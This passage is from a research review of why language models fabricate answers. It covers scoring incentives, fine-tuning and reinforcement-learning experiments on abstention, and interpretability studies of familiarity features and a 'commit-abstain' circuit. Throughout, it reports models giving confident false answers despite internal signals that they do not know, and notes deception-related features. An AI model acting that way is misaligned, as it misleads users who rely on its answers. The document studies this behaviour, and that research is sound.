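They also tested a simple way to reduce fabrication. The model answered twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it replied "I don't know". When the prompt stated that there was no penalty for wrong answers, abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

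The table shows average scores without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
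| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, for every model. A developer who judged methods by accuracy alone would reject the check, even though it greatly reduces false answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the scores imply that errors fell from about 28% of questions to about 9%. When the prompt states the rule, the check improves every model's score at every penalty.

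The models also responded to the stated rule without the check. Kalai and colleagues found that, on the same questions, models abstained more as the penalty rose in all cases but one. The models must have been somewhat selective about when they abstained, because abstaining at random would have moved their scores at a penalty of 1 towards zero. Stating the rule instead raised all four scores, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22, though some of the gain could also come from more careful answers. This is evidence against the claim in *Incentives or Ontology?* that models have no internal signal of their own ignorance.

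The models were still far too willing to answer. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. If the models had followed the rule with accurate estimates of their chances, their accuracy would have been above both thresholds.

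A stated rule had its clearest effect on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. With no rule in the prompt, it answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on only 1.5%. Correct answers rose to 21.8% and wrong ones to 76.7%, raising its conditional fabrication rate from 25% to 98%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong.

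These results show that models respond to instructions, but not that past rewards caused the guessing. A model will also answer in French when the prompt asks for French, but that doesn't explain why it otherwise answers in English. Post-training teaches models to follow many kinds of instructions, so a model that guessed for some other reason could still abstain more when told that errors are heavily penalized.

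### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) changed the training itself. Their fine-tuning involved no scores, but it created a similar incentive by teaching the model to give the supplied answer even when the model had no basis for it.

They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and factual questions built from Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples, each time taking one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

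The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple linear formula described the effect well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

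where accuracy is in percentage points, and $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned.

The damage extended to facts that the model had known well. After 50 passes of training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions that the base model always got right under greedy decoding, compared with 98% after 50 passes on well-known facts. Performance also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

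Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. That is plausible, but the main experiment gave the model no way to abstain, so every failure counted as a wrong answer. The model might instead have lost access to facts it once knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possibility, based on work by Sun and colleagues. After a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so the model may give them as answers to the wrong questions.

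Gekhman and colleagues also ran an experiment that allowed abstention. They took a dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The table shows the effect on the test questions when training stopped at the best point.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
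| The true answer | 43% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% | 35% |

Both models saw the same questions, so the difference comes from the replies they were trained to give. The change removed more than half of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by seven points. This is good causal evidence that training targets affect guessing, although it comes from a single model that is now old.

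### Reinforcement learning with no credit for abstaining

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested something closer to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer scored 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention scored 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

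After this training, all four models abstained less on questions that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on maths problems with faults such as missing information fell from 30% to 8%. Most rates after training were below 10%, and several were at or near zero.

This supports the incentive explanation more directly than the prompting experiment does, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The models were trained only on problems that have answers, so they might have stopped abstaining through lack of use, regardless of how abstentions were rewarded. A better control would train the same models on the same problems with a penalty for wrong answers.

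*AbstentionBench* found a similar loss in models trained to reason step by step. Two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained on questions that should be declined 24% less on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where these models perform best. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy but generally made abstention worse.

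Rewards can't be the direct cause of that loss, because developers made both models by training them to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. Those solutions may have passed on habits that rewards had produced in the stronger model, or they may simply have contained few abstentions.

The benchmark's test of the Tülu 3 models is more informative because their developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Post-training as a whole improved both accuracy and abstention, except on questions whose context leaves out necessary details. But the last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. Differences between model families can't explain the drop, since the comparison follows one model through its training. But the last stage also trains on new problems, so the reward is not the only thing that changes.

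Some reasoning models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that such models have internal information about whether a problem can be solved but do not use it to abstain. Rewarding right answers could produce this pattern without removing the model's ability to recognize an unanswerable question.

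### Rewarding abstention

If rewards for answering reduce abstention, rewards for abstaining should restore it. To test this, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. Only "I don't know" earned a point on these problems. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mix of problems.

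| Model | Abstentions, unanswerable maths | Abstentions, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The three larger models learned to abstain, but the smallest needed a larger share of unanswerable problems to do so. Accuracy fell by at most five points on most other maths tests. However, when half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable maths fell from about 55% to 45%.

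The gains seem to carry over from maths to factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", which were not part of training. But every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything other than maths would score 100%. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better judgement.

If a problem has an answer but the model can't find it, abstaining still earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. The training therefore teaches a model to recognize faulty questions but not gaps in its own knowledge. The question about the minor botanist's birth year has an answer, so under this reward the model should still guess.

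A reward with three levels avoids this problem. In his talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a negative score for a wrong answer. The model then gains from abstaining whenever its chance of being right is too low, whether the question is faulty or just hard. The reinforcement learning experiment by Kang and colleagues, which changed only the reward for abstaining, remains the cleanest test of the incentive explanation.

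*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) links better abstention to a reward for efficient reasoning. This fits the finding in *AbstentionBench* that longer reasoning tends to make abstention worse. It also suggests that features of a reward other than how it scores abstentions may affect how often models guess.

### Knowledge and guessing vary separately

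If accuracy tests were the main influence on models, the models that score highest on them should also guess the most. One prominent result fits this prediction. Live in the Future, a website, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience in spring 2026, the highest accuracy recorded on that benchmark until then. When it failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer nearly nine times out of ten, which comes to roughly 38 false answers for every 100 questions on the test.

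The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues show a weaker connection. The rates below are calculated from their published scores for prompts with no stated rule. The scores for the four larger models are rounded, so those models' rates could be off by a few points.

| Model | Accuracy | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 92% |
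| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini guess about equally often when they don't know the answer, although one gets more than three times as many questions right as the other. Knowing more leaves a model with fewer questions on which it might fabricate, but it doesn't make the model more likely to abstain on the questions it can't answer.

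The differences are also hard to explain by public leaderboards alone. Developers compete on much the same tests, but their models' rates range from 25% to 97%, with OpenAI models at both ends. Leaderboards may push every developer towards guessing, but something in each model's own training must determine how much it guesses.

Live in the Future calls GPT-5.5's result "structurally inevitable", but the research it cites claims this only for base models.

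### Whether fabrications are guesses

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes the incentive explanation furthest. He recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school, but he was too embarrassed to write "John Smith" as the answer to a history question, although the name had perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. A language model has no such embarrassment, and over trillions of tokens even wild guesses are sometimes right. He therefore thinks the puzzle is why models ever abstain, and he answers that companies train them to do so after pretraining.

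Alexander claims that a model knows its guess is probably wrong, and cites research in which features related to deception become active while a model fabricates. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it, and a feature that responds to deception might also respond to fiction or other invented material. To support Alexander's claim, the feature would have to track the model's chance of being right, and steering it would have to change whether the model answers.

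The behavioural evidence is mixed. GPT-5-mini fits his description well, since it abstained mostly on questions where its guesses turned out to be wrong, and guessed freely when errors carried no penalty. The negative scores at high penalties fit less well, because a model that estimated its answer was probably wrong should have abstained when an error lost nine points. Either the models' estimates of being correct were too high, or those estimates had too little influence on what they wrote.

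His account of pretraining is also too simple. He writes that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones, but the cross-entropy loss severely penalizes misplaced confidence. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has a loss of about 5.9 on the date. If it puts 99% on one wrong date and spreads the rest evenly, the loss is about 10.5. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate probabilities, and a single false date appears only when the software has to pick a token from them. The comparison with a student in an exam suits accuracy tests and reinforcement learning much better.

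## How models recognise what they know

To test the faulty-boundary explanation, researchers have to find the model's internal signal of whether it knows a subject, then change that signal without changing the question.

### Finding features for known and unknown subjects

Ferrando and colleagues searched for the signal in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, and repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the pretrained model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. Apart from some lucky guesses, these labels reflect what the model can recall rather than how often a name occurs in the training text.

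Familiarity need not correspond to any single number in a hidden state. To isolate it, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_j(x)$ is how active feature $j$ is. JumpReLU sets any activity below a threshold to zero. Training minimises

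$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features, so the network learns to use few of them. It receives no labels.

For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active on the last token of unknown and known names:

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

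Here $f_j$ is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. Known-entity features get the reverse score. The researchers then compared features by their lowest score across the four kinds of subject and took the one with the highest, which ruled out features that worked for only one kind, such as films. The best features were in the middle layers.

The chosen known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", while the chosen unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered names are informative because almost all their letters match familiar text. The unknown-entity features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

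The features are far from perfect detectors. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested them on 800 subjects that were not used to select the features. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature with an AUROC of 0.745.

### Turning the features up and down

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which can abstain. They asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects and added the unknown-entity direction at the end of the subject's name and at the end of the user's message. The model then abstained almost every time, for all four kinds of subject. It also abstained when asked about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it abstain slightly less often. In one case, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't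 exist, but made up an answer after steering.

They also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions fell sharply. This ablation is harder to dismiss than the steering, which added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. However, the ablation also affects every layer and token at once. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

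The features affect recall as well as abstention. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. When a model completes a sentence about a film, early heads gather the film's name at its last token, and later heads copy a fact about the film, such as its director, from there to the end of the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads put less weight on unknown names than on known ones. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced the weight even for a famous subject, and turning up the known-entity feature raised it.

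This complicates the result with the famous player. After steering, the attention heads that would retrieve the answer may have stopped doing so, in which case the model has no retrieved answer to withhold. The feature may therefore help cause the ignorance that the model then reports.

### Why a pretraining feature works in a chat model

The autoencoders learned their features from the pretrained version of Gemma 2, but these features also changed the chat model's behaviour. Pretraining does little to teach a model to reply "I don't know", but a familiarity signal is still useful, since looking up facts helps only when there are facts to find. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training repurposed this signal. Google had trained Gemma 2 on examples of declining to answer, and the easiest way for the model to learn them may have been to link declining to the familiarity signal it already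 had.

Two later papers fit this view. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) constructs a direction in Gemma 2 2B that separates cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" from confident ones. In the pretrained model, real subjects lay further towards the cautious end than invented ones. In the chat model, invented subjects lay further towards that end, although the direction had hardly changed. *H-Neurons* (2025) traces neurons associated with hallucination in chat models back to pretraining. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to accept false premises and to follow harmful instructions, so the neurons seem to be related more to compliance than to knowledge.

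### The default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ferrando's method finds individual features but not the path from a name to an abstention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with a trained substitute that uses 30 million features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they used the substitute to graph which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the next token. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

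The first example was an unknown person, Michael Batkin. The model continued the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing in chat format, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The name was equally unfamiliar both times, so unfamiliarity alone didn't determine whether the model fabricated.

In the graph for the chat version, features related to sport favoured naming a sport, but a stronger path through a group of "can't answer" features favoured "I apologize". Features that are active in almost any chat activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the group's activity further.

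For the question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive. Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the default. When Lindsey and colleagues activated these features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed the features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

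In the third example, the model fabricated an answer without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan example were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

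Anthropic calls this a "misfire" of the known-answer circuit. The familiarity of Karpathy's name is enough to weaken the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model lacks the particular fact it needs. It produced that particular title because it recalled false associations. Distance from the training data is a poor explanation, because the model fabricated an answer about the better-known researcher and declined to answer about the lesser-known one.

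The share of fabrications that arise this way is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are from those successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse. They also had to change features by large amounts relative to the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

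A signal about the answer would be more useful in the Karpathy case than a signal about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate for such a signal in Gemma 2B, a small chat model. They examined the hidden state just before the reply began, using only questions that the model went on to answer. One feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The hidden state therefore carried some information that an error was likely, but the model answered anyway.

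### Other influences on "I don't know"

Factors other than lack of knowledge can activate the path to "I don't know". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) describes a small experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was told to be a preschool student and then asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when it was given no such instruction or was told to be a graduate student.

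The graph showed that features for children speaking and for role-play strengthened the "I don't know" path, as did a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved". That last feature was also active for the graduate student, who answered, so it can't produce an abstention by itself. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answered, and turning it up made the preschooler more likely to decline. The experiment rests on a single graph, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary, but it does show a model abstaining on a question it can answer about a familiar subject.

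The kind of subject also matters. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that Google's Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real Polish athletes, writers and musicians, depending on the group, but only 3% of questions about cities. He attributes this to a learned caution about biography. The kind of answer requested makes a difference too. Lu and colleagues used only invented subjects and still found large differences between, say, questions asking for a constellation and questions asking for a chief executive. A signal that registered only whether the subject was known couldn't explain those differences.

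Nearly all the work on familiarity signals concerns names. The signals carry over from one kind of name to another. Brzezinka found that his earlier measure, developed on athletes, also separated known from invented cities, writers and musicians. Researchers have done little to test whether anything similar applies to questions without a named subject, such as why a chemical reaction stops.

### Replications and failures

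Brzezinka also provides the clearest replication of the steering result. He took the average difference between Gemma-4-12B's hidden states for famous athletes and for obscure or invented ones, and added or subtracted it at one layer. Shifting the hidden states for famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention from 24% to 100%. Shifting those for obscure or invented athletes towards "familiar" lowered abstention from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies.

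These pushes were much smaller than those in the original study. A push of about 13% of the hidden state's length was enough to eliminate abstention, and one of about 39% made the model abstain every time. Pushes of the same size in random directions never produced an abstention, and strong ones turned the output into nonsense. But Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to calculate it, with only 42 in each group, and applied it throughout the reply.

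Results from the unsteered model support the boundary explanation less strongly. Among the famous athletes, the few that Gemma-4-12B declined to describe were mostly those with weaker familiarity signals. Among obscure and invented athletes, the signal barely predicted whether the model would decline or fabricate. If misfires of this signal caused most fabrications, it should have predicted them better in this group.

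Other attempts at steering failed. Galeone and colleagues perfectly separated invented from real subjects in Gemma 2 2B, with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer on. But adding the direction that best separated their hidden states made the model fabricate more, and amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change how often it abstained. Ferrando and colleagues steered the same model successfully, so the choice of feature and layer must matter a great deal. These results also mean that a direction can detect unknown names without controlling how the model responds to them.

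Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a familiarity feature with an AUROC of 0.814 in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. Steering it had no effect on abstention. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers on known subjects from 62% to 77% and reduced correct ones from 8% to zero. An ablation can thus increase fabrication by damaging recall, without showing anything about how the model normally chooses between answering and abstaining.

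Steering has had some practical success. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, report directions that change how often a model invents facts about subjects it doesn't know, with little other disruption. Yang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, train the effect of such steering into the model's weights, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs. The benefit extends to subject areas outside the data used for this training.

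### Natural and exaggerated values

Strong steering can change behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li checked for this using Ferrando's two features in Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the steering effect, raising abstention on 400 questions about unknown subjects from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-entity feature, only at the name, to a value near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary text. Abstention changed by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting the feature beyond its ordinary range raised abstention by 12 points.

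They also swapped the feature's value between matched questions, one about a known subject and one about an unknown subject. If the model relied on the feature, it should then abstain on the known-subject question about as often as it normally does on the unknown-subject one, and vice versa. Che and Li repeated the test with a broader direction, the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown subjects. Without any swap, abstention rates for the two kinds of question differed by 28 percentage points in Gemma and 45 in Llama. The table shows how much of that difference each swap reproduced or removed.

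| Exchanged value | Model | "Unknown" value in known-subject question | "Known" value in unknown-subject question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Broader direction | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Broader direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows is clearly different from zero. So although the published features can be used to steer whether the model abstains, they carry little of the model's own distinction between known and unknown subjects.

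The broader direction better supports the boundary explanation. In Llama, setting the direction to a value that occurs naturally with unknown subjects was enough to make the model abstain about known subjects almost as often as about unknown ones. But removing that value from questions about unknown subjects had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information or compensate for the loss. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. The signal appears to be real but distributed, and no single feature found so far accounts for it.

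### What steering settles about distribution shift

Steering changes the internal signal without changing the question. The model went from declining to inventing an answer after the intervention, even though the name "Wilson Brown" was as rare in the training text as before. The input's distance from the training data therefore can't explain the change. Random sampling can't explain it either, at least in Brzezinka's main experiment, which used greedy decoding.

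In Gemma-4-12B, the effect of steering depended on the direction of the push. Pushing the hidden states one way produced abstention, pushing them the other way produced invented biographies, and random pushes of equal size produced neither reliably. These results count against explaining fabrication by distribution shift, if shift is measured as distance in the hidden states. Steering can create such a shift, since adding a vector twice as long as the hidden state produces a state unlike any the model computes from ordinary text. But if that distance caused fabrication, strong pushes in any direction should have caused it.

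A better reply is that the signal may itself be a detector of unfamiliar input that the model learned in pretraining. A rare name would then activate the signal because the name is rare, and the signal would determine whether the model answers. On this view, distribution shift and the knowledge boundary are two stages of one mechanism, and steering sets the second stage directly. The steering experiments don't rule this out, because they don't test what normally activates the signal.

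Some evidence suggests that a model's familiarity signal depends on how often a subject appeared in its training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) finds that the way models represent facts is related to how often the terms occur in the training data, though it makes no causal claim. Brzezinka comes closer to a causal test with PLLuM, a family of existing models trained further on Polish text. He measured the correlation between a model's familiarity signal and the popularity of real Polish subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views. After the further training, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the one built on Mistral-NeMo. More exposure to Polish text seems to have made the signal follow popularity more closely.

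If the two accounts describe one mechanism, it works differently from the simple distribution-shift explanation. In a chat model that declines by default, an unfamiliar name should lead to abstention, as it did for Batkin and Batson. Fabrication becomes likely when the detector fails to flag an unfamiliar name, or when the name is familiar but the fact is not. Distance from the training data would then protect against fabrication, provided the detector works and post-training has connected it to abstention.

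Models often don't abstain even when they carry a signal that a subject is unfamiliar. The largest PLLuM, Bielik and Qwen3 models that Brzezinka tested each gave 1,600 answers about real and invented Polish subjects without abstaining once. All three carried a signal that separated real subjects from invented ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Further training on Polish text improved this separation but didn't make the models abstain. It remains unclear how such a signal leads to abstention, a step that Nguyen and colleagues study as a commit-abstain circuit.

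## Why models answer despite internal signs that they should not

A reasoning model can write that a problem lacks a necessary fact and then answer it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* gives the example of a problem about a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, with no rate given for the earlier minutes. Small Qwen3 models often write within a few sentences that the rate is missing, then assume one and give an exact price. Qwen3-4B's reasoning identified the fault in nearly four out of five unanswerable test questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of the questions whose fault it had identified.

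Here the model fabricates even though its own text contains the reason to abstain. This is the version of the boundary explanation in which the signal is correct but influences the reply too little.

### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues looked inside models for the point at which the signal fails to stop them from answering. They tested ten post-trained models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about topics such as unsolved problems and future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 look as if the accompanying passage answers them, but it doesn't. MuSiQue requires a model to combine several documents, and its unanswerable questions lack one of the documents needed.

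Before a model writes a token, it gives every token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and counted every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the score of the best answering token and $z_{a^*}$ that of the best abstaining token. Suppose "Yes" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 12. The margin is 2, which makes "Yes" about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable, and greedy decoding selects it. A negative margin means that the model prefers to abstain.

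The margin covers only the first token, but its sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions began like an answer but did not end up giving one.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models' states before replying contained information about whether to answer. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Random sampling can't have caused these errors, because the models used greedy decoding. Distance from the training data is also an unlikely cause on SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions closely resemble its answerable ones.

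The models made the opposite mistake about as often. The table shows four of the ten models, with averages over the three datasets.

| Model | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions where it favours answering | Answerable questions where it favours abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.82 | 11% | 45% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.86 | 16% | 37% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.88 | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 41% | 25% |
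| Mean of all ten | 0.81 | 27% | 29% |

Phi-4 and Ministral 14B distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well, but Ministral favours answering more than twice as many of the unanswerable ones. How often a model fabricates therefore depends on its threshold for answering as well as on how good its internal signal is.

### Locating the components

A model's final hidden state is the sum of what its components add to it. These components are attention heads and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The margin is therefore also a sum:

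$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x)$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ collects a few remaining terms. Positive contributions favour answering. If the early layers add 6 and the late layers subtract 4, the margin is 2 and the model answers. If the late layers subtract 7 instead, the margin is −1 and the model abstains.

To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each candidate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They kept the model's weights fixed and trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training from those gate values in two separate runs, one that also pushed every gate toward 1 and one that also pushed every gate toward 0.

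The researchers set aside nearly half of the components because their gates followed the pressure. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. Together these components form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. They gated only 72 to 87 candidates per model, which limits the circuit's size, but testing four times as many in three models added at most three components to any circuit.

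In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 60% of the layers, even in the five models where abstention-promoting components were more numerous overall. The running total of contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers, even on questions the model went on to decline. It then fell sharply on those questions, but kept rising until about 90% on questions the model wrongly answered.

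Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for answering builds up early and that a later correction is often too weak to reverse it. The running total is good evidence for a late correction, but it counts only what each component adds directly to the margin. If an early component detects a faulty question and activates a later component, the total counts that effect only at the later component, so the model may detect the fault long before the margin reflects it.

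### Removing and amplifying the components

If the labels are accurate, removing the commitment-promoting components should make models abstain more. Only Gemma 3 4B did. On average, 31.7% of all test questions switched from abstention to an answer, and 3.4% switched the other way. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60.0% and zero. The margin also became worse at separating the two kinds of question. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed equal numbers of randomly chosen components.

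Removing the abstention-promoting components also led to more answers on average, as expected. The switches were 17.1% towards answering and 7.8% towards abstaining. But two models accounted for more than half of the switches towards answering, and in four of the ten models, switches towards abstaining were more common.

The labels are misleading because the gating procedure compares a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, regardless of whether those contributions favour answering or abstaining. The table gives an example from the paper's appendix, followed by an invented one.

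| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −2 | Commitment-promoting |

The component in the top row always pushes the model toward answering, but it gets the abstention label because it pushes harder on unanswerable questions. The component in the bottom row only ever pushes toward abstaining, and does so when abstaining is correct, yet it is labelled "commitment-promoting". Removing components like the one in the bottom row would make a model answer more, as happened in most of the models.

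Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect this difference, and they suggest that the removal result occurs because commitment-promoting components maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question. That seems right, but it means that the circuit isn't simply one group of components promoting answers and another promoting abstention.

The effects of amplifying the components fit their labels better. Tripling the output of the commitment-promoting components reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 21% of answerable questions. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components reduced wrongful answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions. Each change made the opposite error more common.

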